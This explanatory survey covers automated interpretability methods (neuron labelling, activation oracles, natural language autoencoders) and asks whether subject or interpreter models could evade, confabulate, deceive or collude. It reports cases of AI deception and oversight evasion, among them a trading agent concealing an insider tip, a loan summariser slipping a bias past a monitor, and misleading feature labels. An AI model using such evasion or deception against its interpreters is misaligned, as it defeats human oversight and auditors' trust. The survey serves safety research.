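# Can a language model deceive or evade the model that interprets it?

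## How one language model is used to explain another

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to explain what happens inside another. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a stack of layers, and converts the final lists into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers in the middle are produced by training rather than chosen by engineers, and a person who looks at them directly learns almost nothing. Since 2023, several research groups have used other language models to interpret these numbers. Those models can process far more material than people can, and they write their explanations in ordinary sentences.

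The *subject* is the model whose internals need explaining, and the *interpreter* is the model that writes the explanation. Some set-ups add a *checker*, a model or procedure that scores the explanation, usually by trying to predict or reconstruct some of the subject's internal values from the text alone.

Researchers in AI safety care about this because a model's answers may leave out something important, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test. Reading the model's internals could reveal that suspicion, if the reading is accurate. But the interpreter is also a language model, and in the newest methods it starts as a copy of the subject, the model it interprets. This raises the questions of whether the subject could evade the interpreter, whether the interpreter could mislead on its own, and whether the two could mislead together. The answers depend largely on what information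 the interpreter receives and how its explanations are checked.

### Activations, features, sparse autoencoders and probes

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an *activation*. Each layer adds something to the list it receives and passes the result on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers also move information between tokens, so the activation at one word can contain a lot of information about the text before it, and even about text the model hasn't written yet. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). When Claude Opus 4.6 is given the first line of a couplet, and that line ends in "grab it", its activation at the line break appears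 to contain the rhyme "rabbit" before it has written any of the second line.

A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as French text or talk of medicine. Single neurons are the obvious units, but they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation, and the feature is strong on a token when the activation extends far along that direction. A *feature label* is a short text that describes what the feature responds to.

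*Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that find such directions without anyone specifying them in advance. Researchers train the network to rebuild each activation $h$ as a sum

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

in which $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are learned directions, and nearly all the strengths $a_i$ are zero for any given token. The hypothesis, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe it, is that these directions mean something more definite than single neurons do. What comes out is a dictionary with a great many entries and no definitions. A person or another model has to write the labels, typically by looking at the texts on which a feature responds most strongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps.

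A *probe* tests for one property that the researcher picks beforehand. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$ and turns the result into a yes or a no. To fit the weights $w$, the researcher needs labelled examples, such as true and false statements with the activations they produce. A probe takes little compute to run and is presumably too simple to add much that the activation doesn't contain. But it outputs only one number, a limit that *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) tries to overcome with a reader that outputs sentences.

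### Explain, simulate, compare

Most later labelling work descends from a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They set out to label every neuron in the GPT-2 models, which were already small and dated. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they used GPT-4 as both interpreter and checker.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes the steps. Researchers ran 50,000 text examples through the subject model and selected the 20 that a given neuron responded to most strongly. GPT-4 received those texts, along with the neuron's response to each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then GPT-4, used a second time as the simulator, received only the description and some evaluation text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would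 respond to each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and around 0 if the description doesn't help predict them.

Correlation was in fact the cheap substitute. The gold standard was to overwrite the neuron's real responses with the simulated ones and see how far the subject's own predictions shift:

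$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\right)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the subject's next-token predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated responses of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean response. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means the subject predicts exactly as before, and 0 means the simulation did no better than using the mean. Most of the published scores are correlations instead, because this score took a lot of compute and the team found correlation a reasonable proxy.

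The choice of evaluation text also affects the score. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activations to predict. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most.

The results were modest. OpenAI announced the work under the same title and released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, roughly one in three hundred, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Labels were worse in later layers and much worse for larger subjects, and they improved only slowly as the interpreter got stronger. One variant did far better by labeling directions instead of neurons. It wrote a label for a random direction, adjusted the direction to agree with the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the average top-and-random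 score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for directions found this way. Some of that gain may reflect cleaner units, but the method also moves the unit towards its label, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

OpenAI also acknowledged that a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Such a label does not explain how the neuron affects the rest of the network either.

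In this design, GPT-4 reads texts with numbers attached, as a person would, and nothing from inside the subject model enters GPT-4's own processing directly. Researchers have since moved from labeling neurons to labeling sparse autoencoder features, but the method is still used. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes how automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, still generally come from asking an outside model to identify the pattern in some text snippets.

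### Readers that answer questions about activations

Later methods replace the printout with the activation itself, which they feed into the interpreter where a word would normally go. The first attempts prompted an unmodified model to describe the activation. That can work, but an activation from deep inside one network is unlike the input another network normally receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents LatentQA, which trains the interpreter, as a remedy for this problem.

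Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a decoder, which started as a copy of the subject model, to answer questions about the subject's activations. To create the training data, they gave the subject a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and collected its activations as it processed the prompt. The prompt determines some of what those activations should contain, so questions about them can have known answers. A commercial language model wrote both the control prompts and the question–answer pairs.

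Karvonen and colleagues widened the training and called the result an *activation oracle*. A prompt to the oracle names the layer, gives a row of placeholder tokens, one per activation, and ends in an ordinary question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the activation goes in at its placeholder by addition:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

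where $v_i$ is the subject's activation and $h_i$ is what the oracle had computed at that position. The fraction strips $v_i$ of its length and the factor $\lVert h_i\rVert$ gives it the length usual at that spot, so the oracle can take in vectors from any layer, or even the difference between two models' activations, without recalibration.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA's questions about system prompts. Others come from seven standard classification datasets, reworded as yes-or-no questions. The largest group needs no human labels. In these examples, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce the tokens that came before or after. Training takes about 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the ordinary version of a model, then tested it on fine-tuned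 variants it had not seen in training. On four auditing tasks, in which the variant had a planted secret or flaw, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method with access to the model's internals.

Activations carry a lot of information about the preceding text, so an oracle might just reconstruct that text and answer from it. This problem, called *text inversion*, complicates evaluation because anyone with the transcript could have worked out the same answer. One test is to train a fact into the subject model's weights and keep it out of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave each model only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%.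 Oracles therefore extract something beyond the text, though not very much on this test. It is unclear how much there was to extract, since the fine-tuned models themselves fell to near chance on yes-or-no questions.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that the original training questions encourage vague answers and guesswork because the activations often lack the information needed to answer them. They instead have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that can't be answered from the text of the first half, but plausibly can be from its activations. This change raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. They call the capability gains marginal but the convenience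 gains substantial.

The choice of metric can also make an oracle look worse than it is. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50 because it almost always answered "No". Yet the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (chance is 0.5 on both measures).

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers but used on questions whose answers are unknown, so users can't check its answers against known ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. One can sample several answers to the same question and keep only those that agree. Bauer and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on a secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about four in five items. This method filters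 out random errors, but would not catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

### Natural language autoencoders

The need for known answers also limits the training of oracles, since researchers can only ask about things they can find out independently. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, doesn't need known answers. It consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor*, which receives only that text, turns it back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information in some form.

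Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, describes the set-up as three copies of one model. The first copy is the subject, which stays frozen, so NLA training uses its activations but never changes its weights. The verbalizer (the interpreter) and the reconstructor (the checker) both begin as copies of the subject.

The verbalizer keeps the subject's full architecture. Its prompt tells it to describe the content of a vector, and the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt. It answers with four or five short snippets of text, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to the one under study, layer $l$, followed by a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.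 Training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h_l \sim \mathcal{H}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h_l)}\left[\lVert h_l - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $h_l$ is an activation from a large collection $\mathcal{H}$, $z$ is an explanation that the verbalizer $AV$ samples for it, and $AR(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of that explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 and score an NLA by its fraction of variance explained (FVE), which sets the error against $V$, the variance of the activations themselves:

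$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{V}, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_l - \bar{h}_l\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\bar{h}_l$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what guessing the average would leave. The formula has the same build as OpenAI's ablation score, but the ablation score depends on whether the subject's behaviour survives the substitution, and FVE only on the distance between two lists of numbers.

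The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the subject, and they need a warm start before this training because a model that has never been given a mid-network activation in place of a word produces nonsense. The researchers cut ordinary text snippets off at random points, recorded the subject's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

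Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start texts without access to the activations. It was instructed to name the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict the next word, so the texts are its guesses about what another model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The layout of the summaries persists through all later training, but it is harder to tell whether any of their content does.

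The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The verbalizer samples explanations for each activation in a batch, and the reward for an explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error, $-\lVert h_l - AR(z)\rVert_2^2$ (in practice the researchers use the logarithm of the error). On the open models they used GRPO, which compares several explanations of the same activation with one another. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from the verbalizer's new explanations. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's wording drifts from that of a reference model.

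An NLA's reconstructor acts as a fixed scorer within any one step, but over the whole run it keeps learning from the verbalizer's texts. In the 2023 method, by contrast, GPT-4 as simulator could not adapt to GPT-4 as labeller. The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the warm start and the drift penalty with keeping the text interpretable.

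FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the NLAs in the paper end at 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Explanations also became more informative during training, as measured by tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. This NLA had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests. A better reconstruction therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, at least when comparing NLAs for different models.

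The couplet about the carrot gives more direct evidence that the explanations are related to what the subject computes. The explanations at the line break mention a rabbit. The researchers replaced these mentions with a mouse and its associations, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the subject's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, but it should not have worked at all if the explanations were unrelated to the subject's plan. This evidence covers only the mentions of the rabbit, and some other statements in the explanations were false.

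Researchers have begun to combine different kinds of interpreter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers further to turn them into activation oracles, with decent results, although a simpler way of preparing the oracle often worked as well. Lin and Chanin fed sparse autoencoder features directly into the public verbalizer for Gemma and got passable labels for some of them, though they do not know why this works.

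### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has already used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The NLAs helped trace a fault in Opus 4.6 to bad training data. For both models, they also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, has separate sections on unspoken awareness of evaluations and of graders.

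Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they planned to include NLA-based checks for such awareness in future audits. This plan does not show that the later system cards of 2026 relied on NLA readings. The Claude Opus 4.7 card follows the Mythos Preview card in reporting "white-box probing," but that term could also cover sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes.

An NLA generates around 500 tokens for each activation it explains, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

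Researchers also have to choose which model to use as the interpreter. Anthropic's NLAs for its largest models typically start from early training snapshots of Claude models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card, reports that the verbalizer in the Mythos Preview audit was an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

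## Error, confabulation, evasion, deception and collusion told apart

An interpreter's account of a subject can go wrong for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Sampling several answers removes only random mistakes. Training a new interpreter helps if the subject has changed since the old one was trained, but not if the information was never in the activation. People often use "deceive" for all of these failures, so this section defines five narrower terms.

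- *Error*: the report is false, for whatever reason.
- *Confabulation*: the report is false and fluent, and no aim of misleading lies behind it.
- *Evasion*: the subject's internals have changed so that the interpreter misses something that is still there.
- *Deception*: a model produces a false report because it is false, and the falsehood serves an aim.
- *Collusion*: two models jointly keep a third party from a truth that at least one of them could report.

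Every confabulation and every deception is also an error. Evasion need not involve a false sentence, since the interpreter may just fail to mention something. Evasion is also defined only by its effect, so a subject can evade the interpreter without trying to hide anything.

An interpreter's report counts as false here when it is false of the subject's internals. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA explanations that described the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The claim had no support as a description of the user, but it was probably a correct report of the subject's own mistake, because the researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated foreign answers.

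### What the subject presents and what the interpreter says

An interpretation can fail because the activation lacks the information or holds it in a form that the interpreter can't read. It can also fail because the interpreter wrongly describes a readable activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) calls content that is absent from the activation a storage gap, and content that is present but that the verbalizer does not convey a readout gap.

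Dingeto could measure both because the test texts came from templates with slots to fill, so Dingeto knew the true content of every activation. Some slots came after the point where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation couldn't contain them. The verbalizers confidently filled in these slots anyway, and were right no more often than chance. In one set of texts, other slots were 55–72% decodable from the subject but appeared correctly in the explanations only 15–26% of the time.

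A freshly fitted, independent probe helps show why an interpreter missed a property. If the probe finds the property, the information was there. If the probe fails too, the information is probably absent, although a linear probe can miss information the subject stores nonlinearly. Calling the failure evasion also requires evidence that the same interpreter correctly read an earlier version of the subject.

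Dingeto's experiments on continued training show the difference between hidden and lost information. Probes fitted to a model at one stage fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The information had survived, because an affine map between the old and new activations, fitted without any labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. When Dingeto instead trained a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions, newly fitted probes lost accuracy as well, so the information was gone. An auditor using an old probe would have seen the same result in both kinds of model, but only those that kept the information meet the definition of evasion, and nothing in their ordinary training had rewarded them for being hard to read.

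Drift matters in practice for NLAs that start from an early snapshot of the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions, but say they did not study this carefully.

A dishonest subject doesn't necessarily have a dishonest interpreter. If auditors ask the subject directly whether it suspects a test, they depend on its honesty. Training rewards a verbalizer for encoding the activation as fully as it can, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even where the subject would not. The incentive makes this a reasonable hope, but a verbalizer is a full language model and could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

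### What evidence would show each one

To show that a report is wrong, researchers need a record of the facts that doesn't depend on it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a parallel with psychological experiments on choice blindness. Participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and on some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice. The transcript provides such a record for an interpreter's claims about the input text, but there is usually none for its claims about what the subject suspects or wants, except in a model organism where researchers planted the answer themselves.

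Confabulation also has a human model, in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, the patient's speaking hemisphere saw a chicken claw and the other hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, the patient said that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that spoke had never seen the snow, and it produced a sensible reason from what it had. (The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga called this system "the interpreter", by coincidence.)

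It is hard to prove that a falsehood has no aim behind it, but one can look for a pattern that an aim would leave. Confabulated claims should be about as common on harmless subjects as on sensitive ones, and about as common where the reader can check them as where the reader can't. Some cases look aimless. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an activation oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names, which seems to help nobody. They also found that the rate of false claims in NLA explanations stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. If false claims had been a good way to earn reward, they would probably have become more common.

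Evidence for deception has to come from comparing behaviour across situations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. The dog may have a view about what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks more likely.

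The same approach would work on an interpreter. Suppose it reports that a subject does not suspect it is being tested, but a probe indicates that the subject does. Researchers could tell the interpreter that the auditor already has the probe's result, or change the set-up so that the answer has no consequences. A confabulating interpreter should mostly answer as before, while a deceptive one should stop giving the false report once it no longer achieves anything. Researchers would also need some sign that the interpreter had registered the truth. A contradiction between its statements is not enough because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a prompt can sometimes change what a model takes to be true, so both statements may be honest.

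The point at which an explanation mentions deception can also help tell these cases apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an audit in which Opus 4.6 had to compute a sum with a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed a discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the causal effect of individual features, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance. That method did not test the references to deception, so the conclusion about planning still depends on an interpreter that is known to confabulate.

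The natural test for collusion is to pair the interpreter with an unrelated checker. If the interpreter reports a fact to that checker but omits it when its usual partner is checking, and the partner passes the incomplete report, both models contributed to the omission. If neither model ever had the fact, they share a blind spot, which is a different problem with different conditions. A pair can also develop a private code, in which the interpreter uses false wording that the checker has learned to decode, without aiming to hide anything from people.

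### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Showing that a model can mislead is little evidence of whether it would. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. In one experiment it reviews, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and the model did. This shows that the model was able to mislead, and perhaps that it was obedient.

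Another experiment comes closer to showing a disposition to deceive. A model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip and was pressured to perform better. When it later reported to its manager, it sometimes hid that it had used the tip, though nobody had told it to lie. But the scenario was fictional, and Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether a model in such a story is really trying to deceive or is playing a deceptive character.

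An interpreter can also have a disposition to mislead and a success rate of zero. It might regularly try to mislead, but so badly that the checker catches every attempt.

When researchers train a verbalizer to give false reports and the checker accepts them, the result is mainly evidence about the checker. To estimate how often ordinary training would produce such a verbalizer, they need base rates from ordinary use and a mundane alternative explanation to compare with. Summerfield and colleagues draw this lesson from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, and when he replayed the tapes, he saw that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

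Activation oracles seem open to similar cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The question "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests an answer to the oracle, unlike "Why did the assistant answer with this?" So an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the subject is hiding something may just reflect the question's wording.

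### Whether deception needs an intention

The definition of deception above contains the word "aim", and researchers disagree about whether a language model can have aims. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by defining deception through behaviour and its effects. Under its definition, a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. The paper defends this definition on practical grounds, arguing that behaviour people would call deceptive in a human carries the same risk whatever is going on inside the system.

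*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its account of deception because nobody has settled whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It adopts the functional account used by researchers on animal behaviour, who faced the same difficulty. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title as Park and colleagues' paper, describes such an account in terms of animal signalling. A signaller sends a signal, a receiver forms a false belief and acts on it, and the signaller benefits.

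These definitions can be tested without first solving the philosophy of mind, but they don't always agree. In a private code, for example, a verbalizer writes something false that the reconstructor uses to rebuild the activation. The falsehood is a means to the reward, and if it regularly misleads human readers, Park and colleagues' definition arguably covers it. The signalling account fits less well, because the verbalizer is rewarded for the reconstructor's response, and the code doesn't mislead the reconstructor. It does give the human reader a false belief, but nothing the human does as a result affects the verbalizer's reward.

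They are also very broad. Park and colleagues count it as a kind of deception when a language model repeats common misconceptions from its training text, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. An interpreter that relies on a few stock phrases could count as deceptive on similar grounds.

The opposing view is that deception requires something like a belief and a goal. The traditional definition of lying, which Park and colleagues set out in an appendix, is to say what one believes to be false with the intention that the listener believe it. Smith and colleagues apply a similar standard to AI systems, adapting a scheme of levels that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect, for example, can't help misleading predators by its shape. The next level is conditioned deception, as when an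 opossum plays dead under threat, or when a model gives wrong answers to any user called Alice because researchers fine-tuned it to. The top level, tactical deception, is the only one in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player who bluffs, for example, would play differently if they believed something different about their opponent.

Smith and colleagues want detectors for the top level, strategic deception. They argue that developers can measure a behaviour like flattery and train it away, but a model that deceives strategically may anticipate the measurement and behave well while it lasts. The levels may also have little in common inside the model, so a detector that works perfectly on strategic deception could miss reflexes, and vice versa.

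This position has a serious problem, which its proponents acknowledge. To label even one example as strategic deception, researchers have to say what the model believes and wants. For current models that is difficult at best, and there may be no determinate answer. Interpreters also raise a regress, because finding out what an interpreter took to be true would mean looking inside it with a probe or another interpreter.

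Park and colleagues reply that models may well have beliefs and goals in the ordinary sense. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whatever the system is made of. On one version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, then promised England to defend it, and then told Germany that it was ready. That sequence is hard to predict without supposing that the system had a goal. Stricter versions of functionalism also require internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour in the right way, and it is an open question whether language models have them.

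The two camps disagree about role-play in a similar way. Park and colleagues think it changes little, since a system that slips into a deceptive role is dangerous anyway. Smith and colleagues think it spoils the evidence, because a detector tested on role-played deception may not work on real deception.

Both sides are probably right for their own purposes. An auditor deciding whether to rely on an explanation doesn't need to know what the interpreter intended, because a false explanation misleads just as much either way. But someone who plans to change the checks needs to know whether the interpreter will adapt, which is a reason to keep the phrase "because it is false" in the definition. With that phrase, the report must depend on what the falsehood achieves, which experiments can test without assuming the model is conscious of anything.

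### Hard cases

Some labels are true but too broad. Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that becomes active when a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. The label "cities" is correct if it only means that the state responds to some cities. But people and simulators use labels to predict when a state will be active, and this one would lead them to wrongly expect a response to Paris, so in practice it is an error. The labels "Texas" and "large southern cities" are harder to separate because both fit all three examples, and a text about Atlanta would help to decide between them. Breadth alone is not a sign of deception, but it would start to look deceptive if an interpreter wrote precise labels for harmless features and vague labels for equally narrow features that an auditor would worry about.

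A subject that represents nothing about being read can't deceive its interpreter, because it has no conception of a reader to deceive, but it can still evade. Smith and colleagues discuss a comparable case involving written text instead of activations. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model kept the bias and got past the monitor. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of describing some applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further experiments could tell.

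An interpreter may also repeat its training data. If what it repeats is false, that is confabulation. If it is true, it is not an error, but it is not evidence about the activation either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from invented documents about an Oxford study, to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. The verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so it had also learned about the study, and its explanations sometimes named the study. It could have read this from the activation or remembered it from training.

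Verbalizers trained at a later layer didn't mention flawed reward models, though they often mentioned particular biases. If the explanations came purely from memory, the layer shouldn't matter much, so the explanations at the earlier layer probably depended partly on the activation. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never saw the documents, and check whether the explanations still mention the study.

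The last case is a frozen subject whose earlier training happened to make it hard to read. It can't change in response to the verbalizer during NLA training. If the interpreter reads an earlier checkpoint correctly but fails on the final checkpoint, and a fresh probe still finds the information in the final one, the subject has evaded the interpreter in the sense defined here, even if training caused this by accident. If no version was ever readable, the failure is a limit of the interpreter rather than evasion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state its trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

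## Feature labels that score well and mislead

A feature label can score well and still omit what an auditor most needs to know, even if nobody intended the omission. Interpreters usually write labels from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and the common scores mostly measure how well a label fits such texts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, still labels its features from their strongest examples, though it treats the labels as aids to the reader rather than definitive names.

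### One feature, ten snippets

Suppose a researcher tests a feature on ten snippets of text. Five are about topic A, with activations of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7. Two are about topic B, with activations of 3 and 3. The last three are about other things, with activations of 0. An interpreter that saw only the strongest examples writes the label "topic A". A simulator using that label predicts "on" (1) for the first five snippets and "off" (0) for the rest.

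The activations have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The predictions have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the covariance between the two lists is 1.65. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{1.65}{3.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.94$$

This would be an outstanding score, since fewer than one in a hundred of OpenAI's neuron labels reached even 0.8. But the label doesn't mention topic B. If topic A is contract law and topic B is hiding things from a client, an auditor who searches the labels for concealment won't find this feature.

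Two other measures help here. *Precision* is the share of the snippets predicted "on" that activate the feature. *Recall* is the share of the activating snippets that the label correctly predicts. The label "topic A" has a precision of 5/5, or 1, and a recall of 5/7, or 0.71. The recall shows that the label omits topic B, but only if the researcher counts a 3 as an activation. With a cut-off at 5, recall rises to 1 and no longer shows the omission.

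The table compares this label with two broader ones. Topic C is the subject of one of the three inactive snippets, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Label | Snippets predicted "on" | Correlation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Topics A and B | 7 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Topics A, B and C | 8 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

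The complete label has a lower correlation than the one that leaves out topic B, because an on-or-off prediction is the same for a 3 as for a 9. A simulator that predicted 8 for topic A and 3 for topic B would reach 0.99, but it would need a label that gives the relative strengths. An interpreter that never saw the weak examples can't write that label. So a researcher who generates several labels and keeps the one with the best correlation may keep the misleading one.

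Real tests can be even more lenient. If topic B is rare, a test set of five top examples and five random ones will probably contain no snippet about it. Replacing the two topic B snippets with inactive ones raises the correlation for the label "topic A" to 0.99.

### Patterns that depend on the sample

The problem is older than automatic labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in an early language model. When the sentences came from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. When they came from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that open with a date. When they came from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

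Each of these patterns would have made a convincing label. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Pairs of annotators, who did not know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists and in only 14% of the random sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the top-ten lists for randomly chosen directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful.

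Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of the activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Similarity among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning. A scorer using test texts from the same dataset would presumably confirm the pattern, so they recommend using several datasets.

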